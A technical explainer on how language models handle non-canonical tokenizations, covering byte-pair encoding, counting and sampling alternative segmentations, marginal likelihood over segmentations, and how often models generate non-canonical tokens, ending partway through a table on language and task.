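# How language models handle non-canonical tokenizations of familiar text

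## Tokens, and the many ways to cut the same text

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text, and nearly all current ones work on tokens instead of letters. A token is an entry in a fixed list called the vocabulary, and it can be a whole word, a piece of a word, a single character or a single byte. A separate program, the tokenizer, converts text into a sequence of tokens before the model runs and converts the output back into text afterwards. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and Meta's Llama 3 has about 128,000.

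A model's vocabulary is large enough that most strings have more than one spelling in tokens. GPT-2's vocabulary contains "the" (token number 1169), but it also contains "t" (83) and "he" (258), so 1169 and the sequence 83, 258 both spell "the". The tokenizer always outputs 1169. That output is the string's canonical tokenization (also called segmentation), and any other sequence of vocabulary tokens that spells the string is a non-canonical tokenization. Developers run the training text through the tokenizer too, so a model ordinarily trains only on canonical sequences.

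Suppose such a model receives 83, 258 instead. If it has learned only what tends to surround token 1169, the pair should be close to gibberish. But the pair might work nearly as well if the network builds a representation of the word that does not depend on one particular token. Experiments with odd segmentations therefore test both robustness and how models represent words.

### How byte-pair encoding works

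Most of today's models use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which began in 1994 as a data compression method. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch adapted it to machine translation in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015). Translation systems of the time typically had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 words and no good way to handle other words. BPE let them represent such a word as a sequence of smaller, known pieces.

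The tokenizer first learns its vocabulary from a corpus. It starts with every word as a row of single characters, closed by an end-of-word marker (written · below). It counts all pairs of neighbours, merges the most frequent pair into a new token, adds that merge to a list, and counts again, until the vocabulary reaches the size that the developer chose. From a toy dictionary of four words (low, lowest, newer, wider), Sennrich and colleagues obtain these merges:

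1. r + · → r·
2. l + o → lo
3. lo + w → low
4. e + r· → er·

To encode new text, the tokenizer applies the list of merges in order. The word "lower" is not in the toy dictionary, but the four merges turn l, o, w, e, r, · into two known tokens, [low, er·].

Current tokenizers usually start from bytes, so they can encode any input. Before merging, they also split the text into chunks at spaces and punctuation, a step known as pre-tokenization. Merges do not cross chunk boundaries, so a word between two spaces always becomes the same token or tokens, as Zheng, Liu and colleagues point out in *Broken Tokens?* (2025). The merges have a fixed order, so the same string always yields the same sequence of tokens.

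That sequence is often not the one a person would pick. GPT-2's tokenizer encodes "Thing" as [T, hing], although [Th, ing] is also available, and it encodes "Thinging" as [T, hing, ing], although [Th, inging] is one token shorter. In *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025) use such cases to show that BPE applies the earliest available merge in its list, so it does not look for the longest match or guarantee the fewest tokens. They also test whether a sequence is canonical by decoding it to text, encoding the text again, and checking whether the same tokens come back. [Th, ing] fails this test because it comes back as [T, hing].

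### Counting the segmentations of a string

Decoding just joins the tokens together, and it is many-to-one: different sequences can give the same string. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, write T(x) for the set of all token sequences that spell the string x:

T(x) = { t ∈ V* : decode(t) = x }

Here V is the vocabulary and V* is the set of all finite sequences of its tokens. The canonical tokenization is one member of T(x).

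A small case shows how to find the size of this set. Take the vocabulary {c, a, t, s, at, ts, cat, cats} and the string "cats". Let W(i) be the number of ways to segment whatever remains after the first i characters. The count is easiest from the right end:

- W(4) = 1. Nothing remains, and there is one way to do nothing.
- W(3) = 1. Only "s" remains, and it is a token.
- W(2) = 2. "ts" remains. Either "t" comes first, leaving W(3) = 1 way, or "ts" is a single token, leaving W(4) = 1.
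- W(1) = 3. "ats" remains. Starting with "a" leaves W(2) = 2 ways and starting with "at" leaves W(3) = 1. "ats" itself is not in the vocabulary.
- W(0) = 5. Starting with "c" leaves W(1) = 3 ways, "cat" leaves 1 and "cats" leaves 1.

The five tokenizations of "cats" are [cats], [cat, s], [c, at, s], [c, a, ts] and [c, a, t, s]. A string of n characters has n − 1 inner boundaries, and each can be cut or left uncut, so there are at most 2^(n − 1) segmentations into strings of characters. For "cats" the maximum is eight, but three of those are impossible because "ca" and "ats" are not in the vocabulary.

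The number of ways to segment a text grows rapidly with its length because the counts for each word multiply. Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Where is the signal in tokenization space?*, counted 52 segmentations of the word "Tokens" under the vocabulary of Llama 2, an earlier Meta model. They report more than 10^267 segmentations for their paper's abstract, which is about 156 words long. A text of 156 words with 52 segmentations each would also have more than 10^267.

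A compact graph can represent all of these sequences, even though there are too many to list. Geh and colleagues use a multi-valued decision diagram, in which each node is a position in the string. Each edge runs from one position to a later one and stands for a token that spells the characters between them. Every path from the start to the end is one segmentation, so the right-to-left count above is a count of these paths. Many paths share the same edges, so the graph stays small while the number of paths grows exponentially.

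### Rules for drawing a segmentation

Researchers can test only a few members of T(x) in an experiment, so they draw them at random. They use quite different rules to do this, but most call the result a random tokenization.

Ghosh and Jyothi draw uniformly from T(x). At each node of the decision diagram, they pick the next token with probability proportional to the number of paths that follow it. In the toy example, the first token is "c" with probability 3/5, the next is "a" with probability 2/3, and the last is "ts" with probability 1/2. The product is 1/5, which is correct because there are five equally likely segmentations. Steger, Li and colleagues observe in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) that if every possible string were a token, this rule would amount to flipping a fair coin at every inner boundary. A ten-letter word such as "revolution" has nine inner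 boundaries, so it would be cut four or five times on average. Uniform draws therefore split text very finely, and in all but very short texts they almost never resemble the canonical sequence.

Zheng and colleagues segment each canonical token separately, drawing uniformly from all the ways to split it, including leaving it whole, with the same weighting by W(i). This keeps every canonical boundary. Under GPT-2's vocabulary, it can turn [T, hing] into [T, h, ing] but can't produce [Th, ing], which moves the boundary. A uniform draw from T(x) can produce both.

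StochasTok, a method by Sims and colleagues, also breaks up canonical tokens. It picks a token at random, replaces it with two smaller tokens that spell it, and repeats this until it has made a set number of splits. Steger and colleagues found two faults in it. Among segmentations with equally many splits, it favours those whose pieces have few alternative splits. It also misses some segmentations. For example, the only pair of tokens that spells "cats" is [cat, s], so StochasTok has to separate the "t" from the "s" first and can never reach [c, a, ts]. Steger and colleagues propose two replacements. StochasTok-Uni allocates splits among the canonical tokens as StochasTok does, but draws uniformly among the segmentations with that allocation. Uniform-k fixes only the total number of splits for the input and draws uniformly among all segmentations with that total, including those that move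 the canonical token boundaries.

*BPE-Dropout* (Provilkov, Emelianenko and Voita, 2019) introduces a method that randomly skips merges during tokenization. At each step, the tokenizer lists the possible merges, drops each one with probability p, and applies the highest-ranked merge that remains. It stops when none remain. Setting p = 0 gives ordinary BPE, and setting p = 1 leaves single characters. Provilkov and colleagues designed the method to train models on varied segmentations, but it can also generate test inputs.

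The toy vocabulary shows how far apart the rules can be. Suppose that its merges are, in order, a + t, c + at, cat + s and t + s, so that the canonical tokenization of "cats" is [cats]. The chances of each segmentation are then:

| Segmentation | Uniform over T(x) | BPE-dropout, p = 0.1 | BPE-dropout, p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| [cats] | 20% | 72.9% | 12.5% |
| [cat, s] | 20% | 8.1% | 12.5% |
| [c, at, s] | 20% | 9.0% | 25% |
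| [c, a, ts] | 20% | 9.0% | 25% |
| [c, a, t, s] | 20% | 1.0% | 25% |
| Average number of tokens | 2.6 | 1.5 | 2.9 |

The distribution can be even more lopsided for real words. In *Distributional Properties of Subword Regularization*, Cognetta, Zouhar and Okazaki (2024) ran BPE-dropout on the word "tokenization" with p = 0.1 and got the canonical [to, ken, ization] in 97.77% of draws. Most of the rest were [to, ke, n, ization]. The value of p is also a poor guide to how much BPE-dropout changes the tokenization. Steger and colleagues applied it 50,000 times to a fifteen-word sentence with the Llama 3 tokenizer. It made an average of 0.75 extra splits at p = 0.1, about 3 at p = 0.25, and about 22 at p = 0.5, where single draws ranged from 6 to 44. In Provilkov and colleagues' translation data, p = 0.1 made sentences about 1.25 times longer, but Chinese and Japanese needed p = 0.6 for the same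 effect.

Character-level tokenization makes every character its own token, so no segmentation has to be drawn at random. For plain English text, where a character is one byte, this is the finest segmentation possible. A Chinese character usually takes up three bytes, so it can be split further.

All of these can be compared by length ratio, which is the number of tokens in a segmentation divided by the number in the canonical one. If "revolution" is one canonical token, then [re, v, ol, ution] has a length ratio of 4 and the character level has a ratio of 10. Steger and colleagues report the average number of splits per canonical token, which is the length ratio minus one as long as the canonical boundaries stay in place. In their sample prompts, the words "What word is the shortest" are five canonical tokens. One StochasTok draw gives Wh-at word i-s the shortest, with seven tokens and a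 ratio of 1.4, and one uniform draw gives W-hat word i-s th-e s-ho-r-t-e-st, with thirteen tokens and a ratio of 2.6. A person would find the second harder to read, and a model very likely would too. A good score on "random" tokenizations therefore means little unless one knows how they were generated, because at a low dropout rate a large part of the test input may be canonical.

A segmentation can have a ratio of exactly 1 and still be non-canonical, as [Th, ing] does. The ratio can also fall below 1; it is 2/3 for [Th, inging]. Ghosh and Jyothi note that few segmentations are shorter than the canonical one, and they treat the canonical length as the practical minimum.

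### What a transformer does with the tokens

Almost all the models in these experiments are transformers. For example, Steger and colleagues trained a small one with about 50 million parameters. It has a table with one row of 512 numbers, called an embedding, for each of its 50,257 tokens. The network receives each token only as the number of its row in this table. The embeddings then pass through eight layers. The hidden state at a token position is the vector of 512 numbers at that position after a given layer.

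Each layer has two parts. One of them, attention, moves information between positions. At each position, the network computes weights for that position and all earlier ones, then adds a weighted mixture of their contents to the hidden state. Steger and colleagues' model has sixteen such mechanisms, called heads, running in parallel in every layer, each with its own weights.

The other part is the MLP (multilayer perceptron, also known as the feed-forward network), which processes each position on its own. In the small model, it expands the 512 numbers to 1,320, then compresses them back to 512. After the last layer, the network uses the hidden state at each position to compute the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next.

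Information moves between tokens only through attention and only from left to right, so the model can combine all the pieces of a word split into three tokens at the third token at the earliest.

A base model has only been pretrained to predict the next token in a very large body of text. To make an instruction-tuned model, developers train the base model further on requests paired with good responses, in a format that marks where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. They often also train it on comparisons between better and worse responses. Both kinds of further training normally use the same tokenizer as pretraining, so they add no non-canonical sequences.

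### What "never seen in training" means

Vieira and colleagues state that a non-canonical sequence cannot occur in the training data, however large the corpus, because the tokenizer cannot produce it. This holds for most models, but some developers vary the segmentation on purpose. DeepSeek-V3's developers, for instance, randomly split some of its multi-character punctuation tokens during training.

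Almost every sentence that a model receives is new as a whole, but non-canonical input is new at a much smaller scale, in its pairs of neighbouring tokens. Vieira and colleagues devised a fast test for canonical BPE sequences that checks only these pairs, so a non-canonical sequence contains at least one pair that canonical text does not. In GPT-2, "t" directly followed by "he" is such a pair. Pre-tokenization causes rare exceptions. For example, two line-break tokens in a row are canonical when more text follows them, but at the end of a text the tokenizer merges them into one.

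The individual tokens, however, are mostly familiar. "t" and "he", for example, both appear in other contexts. Sennrich and colleagues mention an exception in a footnote. Their vocabulary contained "safeguar", an intermediate step in building "safeguard", but every occurrence of it in their training text had been merged into the longer token. Canonical encoding almost never produces such tokens, and none appeared in their test data. A random draw from T("safeguard") easily could produce one, and the model would then receive a token it had barely been trained on.

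Even when a model has never seen an exact token sequence, ordinary text has also given it a good deal of practice with similar ones. A typo in a common word usually breaks its token into fragments, and the model still has to predict the rest of the sentence. Rare words and names are routinely split into several tokens. People spell words out letter by letter, with hyphens or spaces in between. Even regular grammar produces mismatches. Zheng and colleagues cite GPT-2's tokenizer, which keeps "dictionary" whole but splits "dictionaries" into [diction, aries], so the singular and plural share no tokens. A model that predicts text well needs some way to connect them, and spelling is the obvious one.

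There are still serious reasons to expect failure. A model learns what a sequence of tokens means from the contexts in which it occurs, and [t, he] has no contexts. The token numbers 83 and 258 have no inherent connection to 1169, so the shared spelling helps only if the model has learned the connection in training. Training has also never corrected the model for a bad prediction after that pair. Ghosh and Jyothi point out that such inputs lie outside the training distribution, where one would generally expect performance to drop. Provilkov and colleagues raised a related concern about BPE years earlier. They argued that a model trained on only one segmentation of each word will probably not learn well how words are composed, and will be fragile when a segmentation goes wrong. Character-level input looks like the worst case, since a single-letter token in ordinary text is more likely to be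 an initial, a list label or a variable name than the first letter of "cat".

The strength of this argument depends on whether practice with typos and rare words carries over to non-canonical tokenizations. If it does, accuracy should decline gradually as the length ratio rises, and hold up best for the languages and words that training text covers most richly. Otherwise, breaking up even a few words of a question should ruin the answer.

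## How much probability models give to alternative segmentations

A language model assigns probabilities to tokens, one at a time, so a string as such has no probability until someone adds up its segmentations. For a token sequence v = (v₁, …, vₙ) that spells the string x, the model's probability is the product of the next-token probabilities:

p(v, x) = p(v₁) × p(v₂ | v₁) × … × p(vₙ | v₁, …, vₙ₋₁)

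If v spells anything else, p(v, x) is 0. The probability of the string is then the sum over all its segmentations:

p(x) = Σ p(v, x), for all v in T(x)

People who report the probability of a text usually count only its canonical segmentation. This is harmless if the other segmentations have very little probability. Their probability also gives a first idea of how a model treats token sequences that were absent from its training data.

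### Estimating the sum

Geh and colleagues proved that, for models that predict each token from the earlier ones, finding the most probable segmentation is NP-hard and computing p(x) exactly is #P-hard. An efficient exact method for either is therefore very unlikely to exist. The compact graph that makes segmentations easy to count does not make these two problems easy, because a token's probability depends on all the tokens before it and so differs from path to path.

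Researchers therefore estimate the sum by importance sampling. They draw segmentations from a distribution q that is easier to sample from, called the proposal, and average the ratio p(v, x) / q(v) over the draws. Dividing by q corrects for segmentations that the proposal draws too often or too rarely. Geh and colleagues use the model itself as the proposal, with a one-step look-ahead. At each step, the sampler zeroes the probability of every token that does not match the next characters of the text, rescales the other probabilities to sum to one, and draws the next token from the result.

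In a made-up example, "cats" has only two segmentations, [cats] and [cat, s]. The model gives "cats" a probability of 0.01 as the next token and "cat" a probability of 0.03. After "cat", it gives "s" a probability of only 0.002, because the plural was always a single token in training. So [cats] has probability 0.01, [cat, s] has 0.03 × 0.002 = 0.00006, and the canonical sequence accounts for 99.4% of the total of 0.01006.

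The sampler, however, rescales 0.01 and 0.03 to 25% and 75%. It picks "cat" three times out of four and must then pick "s". The ratios are 0.01 / 0.25 = 0.04 for [cats] and 0.00006 / 0.75 = 0.00008 for "cat" followed by "s". Over many draws they average to 0.01006, the true value. But five draws have a 24% chance of containing no [cats], and the estimate is then 0.00008, less than a hundredth of the true value.

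This happens with real models too. In *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization*, Pohl, Cognetta and colleagues (2025) ranked 1,000 segmentations of each test string by their probability under the model and under the look-ahead sampler. The average rank correlation was between 0.58 and 0.80, depending on the model and the length of the string, where 1 means identical order. They also built an estimator that needs no generation. It takes every sequence that differs from the canonical one by a single split token, adds other short segmentations drawn uniformly without repeats, and sums the probabilities. Because it counts each sequence only once, the total is a lower bound on the true value. For the non-canonical part of the sum, the look-ahead estimate fell below this bound in 52% to 83% of cases, depending on the model and dataset, so look-ahead estimates tend to be too low.

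### Why the canonical sequence usually dominates

For an ordinary English word, the distribution is extremely lopsided. For "Tokens", Llama 2 puts about 0.996 of the probability on the canonical [Tok, ens], and the other 51 segmentations share 0.004. Their probabilities differ so much that Geh, Zhang and colleagues plotted them on a scale reaching down to 10^-40 on their poster, *Where is the signal in [token,iza,tion] space?*

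Models give alternative segmentations little probability because each training step raises the probability of the token that actually comes next at the expense of all the others, and that token is always canonical. Each departure from the canonical segmentation therefore reduces the probability by a large factor, and two departures reduce it by roughly that factor squared. Suppose a text has 100 tokens, each of which can be split in ten ways, and each split reduces the probability by a factor of 100,000. The 1,000 sequences with one split then add up to 1% of the canonical sequence's probability. There are nearly half a million sequences with two splits, but together they add only 0.005%, so most segmentations contribute almost nothing to the text's total probability.

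Pohl and colleagues observed this pattern in Llama 2 and Google's Gemma 3. The canonical sequence held most of the total probability, and sequences one split away from it held much of the rest. Some methods already depend on this concentration. For example, *Cross-Tokenizer LLM Distillation through a Byte-Level Interface* (2026) computes the probability of the next byte by summing over a small set of candidate segmentations and dropping those far less probable than the best one.

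### The gap over whole texts

Cao and Rimell (2021) made the first careful estimate for longer texts in *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations*. They trained transformers on English and German news with a unigram tokenizer, which gives each token a probability of its own and picks the segmentation with the highest product. It can also draw random segmentations, so it can serve as the proposal distribution. They drew 128 segmentations of each document and measured how including them changed perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words that would leave the model just as uncertain. On English news, perplexity fell only from 22.62 to 22.56. On abstracts of scientific papers, which were unlike the training text, it fell from 179.20 to 175.87, or 1.9%. About five segmentations contributed nearly all of the summed probability.

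Some of their estimators gave impossible results. On German Wikipedia, plain sampling estimated a perplexity of 69.44, higher than the 66.08 for the canonical sequence alone. Higher perplexity means lower probability, but the total probability over all segmentations includes that of the canonical sequence, so the total can't be lower. Always including the canonical sequence in the sample solved the problem.

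Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, tested two existing models with BPE tokenizers, a small GPT-2 and the multilingual BLOOM with 1.7 billion parameters. Their sampler uses the model to score up to 128 segmentations of the whole next word, always those with the fewest tokens, and draws one in proportion to its probability. In the "cats" example it would pick [cats] 99.4% of the time, so it avoids the one-step method's problem. They drew 30 segmentations of each text (most texts were 800 tokens long) and measured the model's bits per character with and without the alternative segmentations.

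| Text | Model | Reduction in bits per character | Words drawn in a non-canonical form |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | GPT-2 | 0.30% | 0.4% |
| Wikipedia | GPT-2 | 0.45% | 0.9% |
| Tweets | GPT-2 | 1.56% | 4.2% |
| Transcribed speeches | GPT-2 | 1.99% | 1.5% |
| Transcribed speeches | BLOOM | 0.23% | 0.4% |
| French | BLOOM | 0.10% | 0.2% |
| Urdu | BLOOM | 1.00% | 1.8% |
| Basque | BLOOM | 1.31% | 3.5% |
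| C++ code | BLOOM | 0.98% | 2.2% |

These percentages are reductions in bits, which are logarithmic, so a reduction of 0.45% does not mean that the canonical sequence holds 99.55% of the probability. For GPT-2 on Wikipedia, the difference is 0.005 bits per character. At roughly four characters per token, a text of 800 tokens has about 3,200 characters, so the difference adds up to 16 bits, which makes the full sum about 65,000 times larger than the canonical term. The canonical sequence can be overwhelmingly likely for almost every word and still be an unlikely way to write the whole text. Using the canonical sequence alone is nearly always fine for judging a model's fit per character, but it can understate the probability of a particular long passage by orders of magnitude.

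The difference comes from a small minority of words. In Wikipedia text, the canonical segmentation had a probability above 0.999 for 90% of words, including "larger", "amphibians" and "superficially", and below 0.5 for only 0.7%, such as "temnospondyls", "brevirostrine" and "semiaquatic". Chirkova and colleagues explain that a common word is one or two tokens long and the model has seen it many times in that form, whereas a rare word consists of several tokens that the model has seldom or never seen together. The model has therefore had little chance to learn which segmentation of a rare word the tokenizer would produce. The speech transcripts in the table fit this explanation, since the same kind of text produced a large gap in GPT-2 and a small one in BLOOM.

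### Which alternatives rank high

For some rare words, models give an alternative segmentation more probability than the canonical one. Geh and colleagues found that Gemma, an earlier Google model, gives [tongue, less] a share of 0.518 of the probability of "tongueless", against 0.474 for the canonical [tong, uel, ess]. The gap is much larger for the invented word "Hypnopaturist", where the canonical [Hyp, nop, atu, rist] gets 0.0004 and [Hyp, no, patu, rist] gets 0.9948. The poster also includes the programming identifier HEADER_DELIMITER, for which a sequence that splits off the leading space gets 0.412, one that breaks "HEADER" into "HEAD" and "ER" gets 0.330, and the apparently canonical sequence, with neither split, gets only 0.010. These are showcase examples, some of them from text that the models had generated in non-canonical form, so they don't show how common such reversals are.

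The last step of a language model is the softmax, which turns a score for each token into a probability by exponentiating the scores and dividing each result by their total. The probability is never exactly zero, so, as Vieira and colleagues point out, every token sequence receives some probability. This would also be true of a network with random weights, so a nonzero probability does not show that a model has learned anything about alternative segmentations, and only the order of their probabilities can be informative.

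Length alone explains part of that order. Each extra token multiplies the sequence's probability by a number below one, so short sequences tend to be more probable than long ones, and the canonical sequence is usually about as short as possible. This may be enough to explain why its near neighbours rank next, and perhaps also the result for [tongue, less], which is one token shorter than the alternative. But the model has evidently also learned something about which pieces go together, because length doesn't explain every case. The two segmentations of "Hypnopaturist" both have four tokens, yet one is about 2,500 times more probable than the other, and in HEADER_DELIMITER two longer sequences are more probable than a shorter one.

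A model could give non-negligible probability to two segmentations of "tongueless" without representing that they spell the same word. It could do so for [tongue, less] because "tongue" is a common word and "less" is a common ending, and for [tong, uel, ess] for unrelated reasons.

Cao and Rimell tested the connection using words that occur more than once in a document. They measured the loss on each occurrence, which is the negative logarithm of its probability, so a higher loss means the model gave the word a lower probability. In the scientific abstracts, the average loss was 9.94 for a first occurrence, 3.97 for a later one in the same tokens, and 14.93 for a later one in different tokens. In the news test set, the figures were 4.19, 2.59 and 16.69. An earlier occurrence apparently didn't help the model predict the word when the segmentation changed.

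Cao and Rimell conclude that the ability to copy a word is tied to its exact tokens. This accurately describes what the model predicts, but it doesn't show that the model fails to recognise the word. A model that had correctly identified the coming word would still favour the tokens it had just seen, making every other segmentation less likely. The alternative would therefore have a high loss in this case too. The comparison also includes the ordinary penalty for an unusual segmentation, which is unrelated to repetition.

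### Treating the alternatives as errors

Cao and Rimell want to credit a model with the probability of every segmentation. Vieira and colleagues want to remove all but one, because they regard any probability on sequences that the training data can't contain as wasted. Let Z be the probability that a sequence drawn from the model is canonical. Their corrected model g sets every non-canonical sequence to zero and scales up the rest:

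g(v) = p(v) / Z if v is canonical, and 0 otherwise

The probability of each canonical sequence rises by the same factor, 1/Z, so the sequences' relative probabilities don't change and the loss on each one falls by −log₂ Z bits.

On held-out newspaper text, this reduced bits per string by about 1%, from 201.0 to 199.1 for GPT-2 small and from 161.5 to 160.1 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Another version needs less computation and works during generation. At each step it blocks every token that would make the sequence non-canonical and spreads its probability over the others, an approach that *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (2025) also uses. This changes the relative probabilities of canonical texts somewhat. On the newspaper text it lowered the bit count by at most 0.6, with no measurable change for the two larger Llama models. On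 Wikipedia text it lowered the count by 0.9 to 2.6 bits and did better than the exact correction for five of the six models.

Vieira and colleagues prove that moving probability from non-canonical to canonical sequences must improve the likelihood of the test text, because that text is canonical. Summing over segmentations must also improve it, because the sum adds positive terms to the canonical one. Since these opposite policies are both guaranteed to improve the likelihood, neither improvement is evidence about which view of the alternative segmentations is right.

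Summing divides the canonical probability by s(x), the canonical sequence's share of p(x), while the correction divides it by Z. Summing therefore gives the higher probability whenever a text's canonical share is below Z. In an example from Vieira and colleagues, a short Wikipedia passage about the actor Robert Boulter, GPT-2 puts only 2.7% on the canonical sequence and ranks it fourth among the segmentations. Summing would raise this passage's probability by at least 5.2 bits, while the exact correction gave GPT-2 models a gain of 1.2 to 2.0 bits. The leading alternatives mostly differ in how they split line breaks and the occasional "@-@", which this dataset uses for hyphens, although one further down the list splits "starring" into [star, ring].

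Another of their experiments gives the best support for calling the alternatives errors. They trained GPT-2 small further on newspaper text, with and without the blocking built in. Blocking reduced the loss by 0.7 bits before this training and by 0.1 bits after it, from 143.7 to 143.6. Ordinary training on similar canonical text had removed most of the benefit of blocking, which suggests that much of the probability given to alternatives reflects a lack of training on that kind of text. This agrees with the larger gaps that Chirkova and colleagues found for tweets and rare words.

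### Choosing answers with non-canonical scores

Probability that is an error from the standpoint of fit could still carry useful information. Geh and colleagues tested this on three multiple-choice benchmarks: HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text; OpenBookQA, on elementary science; and SocialIQA, on everyday social situations. The models were Llama 2, Gemma and Mamba, the last of which is a state space model, an alternative to the transformer. Normally the model picks the answer whose canonical sequence is most probable given the question. Geh and colleagues scored each answer x with a mixture:

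score(x) = α × (canonical probability of x) + (1 − α) × (sum of the non-canonical probabilities of x)

At α = 1 this is the usual method, and at α = 0 it excludes the canonical sequence. They estimated the second term by look-ahead sampling, with up to 256 samples, on subsets of 1,000 questions. The mixture improved accuracy across the benchmarks and for all three architectures when they tuned α and the number of samples. The gains were modest. On HellaSwag, the better models' accuracies were between 55% and 61% at all values of α.

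Tuned results need some caution because the usual method is one of the available settings, so the best mixture can never do worse than it on the questions used for tuning. If the canonical sequence holds 99.6% of an answer's probability, equal weights leave the ranking almost unchanged. The alternatives count for as much as the canonical term only when α, the weight on the canonical term, is about 0.004. In some of the tuned settings, α was 0.

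Geh and colleagues read the gains as evidence that the alternative segmentations carry signal. The gains may also simply be an ensemble effect. Averaging several imperfect scores of the same answer cancels some of their errors, just as averaging the votes of several models often beats a single model. Geh and colleagues' slides list "More inference time compute, better performance" among the takeaways, which fits this reading. The two explanations overlap because averaging pure noise does not raise accuracy, so an ensemble of segmentations can help only if the individual scores contain some information about which answer is right.

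How much information they contain is easier to see when the canonical score is left out altogether. Pohl and colleagues did this with 250 questions from each of three benchmarks: OpenBookQA, the medical test MedMCQA, and the science test ARC. Guessing would get about 25% right. These are the results for the largest model of each family in the experiment:

| Model | Benchmark | Canonical only | Non-canonical only, look-ahead sampling | Non-canonical only, listing neighbours |
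|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | OpenBookQA | 63.7% | 61.6% | 59.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | MedMCQA | 36.6% | 40.7% | 39.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | ARC | 68.6% | 65.3% | 61.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | OpenBookQA | 84.0% | 46.0% | 67.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | MedMCQA | 67.9% | 43.4% | 51.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | ARC | 93.4% | 52.8% | 81.1% |

Alternative segmentations therefore carry plenty of signal, but less than the canonical sequence. Scoring the canonical sequence gave higher accuracy in 12 of 15 combinations of model and benchmark. The exceptions were MedMCQA with both sizes of Llama 2, and OpenBookQA with the smallest Gemma 3. All three differences are around four points or less, and the standard error is about three points for an accuracy near 40% on 250 questions. The results also depend heavily on the estimator. On ARC, Gemma 3 27B loses 12 points with one method and 41 with the other, so a weak result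 can come from poor sampling as easily as from the model.

Even the 81% doesn't show that Gemma understands text in unfamiliar pieces, because most of the non-canonical probability belongs to sequences with a single split, in which every other token is canonical. The score of such a sequence is close to the canonical score multiplied by a penalty for the split, and most of its information comes from the intact words. This also allows a third explanation of Geh and colleagues' gains, which is that the mixture may partly undo a bias against long or unusual wording without adding any information about meaning. Canonical scoring puts answers with more words, or rarer ones, at a disadvantage because each additional token lowers the product of the token probabilities. These answers also have more places where a split lowers the probability only slightly, so their non-canonical sum is larger relative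 to their canonical probability.

Pohl and colleagues also had Gemma 3 translate English sentences into German and Czech, four times each, and used either score to choose among the four. For the 27B model, the German translations chosen by canonical scoring reached 84.0 on an automatic quality measure, and those chosen by the two non-canonical methods reached 84.3 and 84.0. The Czech figures were 88.3, 88.1 and 88.2. The choice of score made little difference here, possibly because four translations of a sentence by the same model are often about equally good. Even a random choice might have done nearly as well.

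## How often models write non-canonical tokens themselves

A model that gives non-canonical sequences some probability will sometimes write one. A sampler generates text by drawing one token at a time from the model's next-token probabilities, and ordinarily nothing stops it from drawing "he" after "t". The canonical share is the percentage of generated texts whose tokens stay the same when the text is decoded and encoded again.

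Geh and colleagues had Gemma, Llama 2 and Mamba write texts of up to 128 tokens without a prompt, and computed the share that were canonically tokenized. This share fell for all three models as the texts grew longer, until a sizeable minority were non-canonical. Most of the non-canonical texts were not in English, and many were code or in languages that use other scripts.

Some decline is inevitable as texts get longer. Chatzi and colleagues proved in *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* that, for BPE and two other common tokenizers, adding tokens to a non-canonical sequence can never make it canonical. In BPE, no merge crosses a boundary that survives into the final output, so the merges to the left of that boundary are the ones the tokenizer would make on that text alone. Every beginning of a canonical sequence is therefore canonical too. For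 example, [t, he, n] is non-canonical because [t, he] is. Apart from rare exceptions caused by pre-tokenization, a text stays non-canonical after a single slip, so the falling curve is not evidence that models slip more often as they write.

### Counting tokens or counting texts

Suppose a model makes such slips independently, at a rate of r per token. The canonical share of texts with n tokens is then (1 − r)^n:

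| Slips per token | 32 tokens | 128 tokens | 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 99% | 96% | 86% |
| 0.3% | 91% | 68% | 21% |
| 3% | 38% | 2% | under 0.001% |

A rate of 0.3% per token sounds negligible, yet it leaves almost a third of 128-token texts non-canonical.

Findings conflict on whether larger models write fewer non-canonical tokens. In informal tests from 2026, one experimenter found that 0 to 5% of tokens were non-canonical, depending on the context, with almost none for English prompts. The rate fell with model size, clearly within model families and more weakly across them. Another group, which counted whole texts instead of tokens, saw no such decline, even in a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters. It also found that text written in response to a prompt stays canonical for longer than free text, and starts to become non-canonical at about 512 tokens.

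Both could be right about size. A model with half the slip rate that writes texts twice as long has about the same canonical share. The canonical share also depends on how the slips are spread across texts. If a tenth of a model's 128-token texts are in a language with a 3% slip rate and the rest have no slips, the average is still 0.3% per token, but the canonical share is 90% instead of 68%.

As part of a study of reinforcement learning, Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, measured both the share of answers that were non-canonical and the share of tokens that differed from the canonical ones. They sampled 2,048 answers per model and setting. When Qwen2.5 0.5B answered English grade-school maths problems in chat format, 5.2% of its answers were non-canonical, but at most 0.08% of tokens differed from the canonical ones in any setting. Their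 counts also give some support to the idea that larger models produce fewer non-canonical answers. On the same problems without the chat format, Qwen3 1.7B gave 8 non-canonical answers and Qwen3 8B gave 1. In chat format, the counts were 3 and 0. These numbers are very small and come from one kind of task.

The sampler's settings probably also matter. Llama 3.1 8B wrote non-canonical answers to 0.24% of Dong and Qin's maths problems, but Chatzi and colleagues measured 4.2% for the same model on similar English problems. Dong and Qin used top-p sampling, which chooses each token from only the most probable ones that together reach 95% of the probability, and so discards many unlikely splits. They also capped answers at 200 tokens, which may explain part of the gap.

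### Language and task

Chatzi and colleagues gave two instruction-tuned models short Wikipedia texts to rephrase, to correct or to translate from English. They ran each of 100 prompts per task and language 100 times. These are the percentages of non-canonical outputs, with Llama 3.1 8B first and Qwen2.5 7B second:

| Output language | Rephrasing | Spell checking | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.2 / 0.7 | 5.5 / 8.6 | – |
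| Portuguese | 2.2 / 3.0 | 11.9 / 16.8 | 3.9 / 10.0 |
| French | 2.2 / 3.7 | 11.8 / 18.4 | 3.5 / 8.6 |
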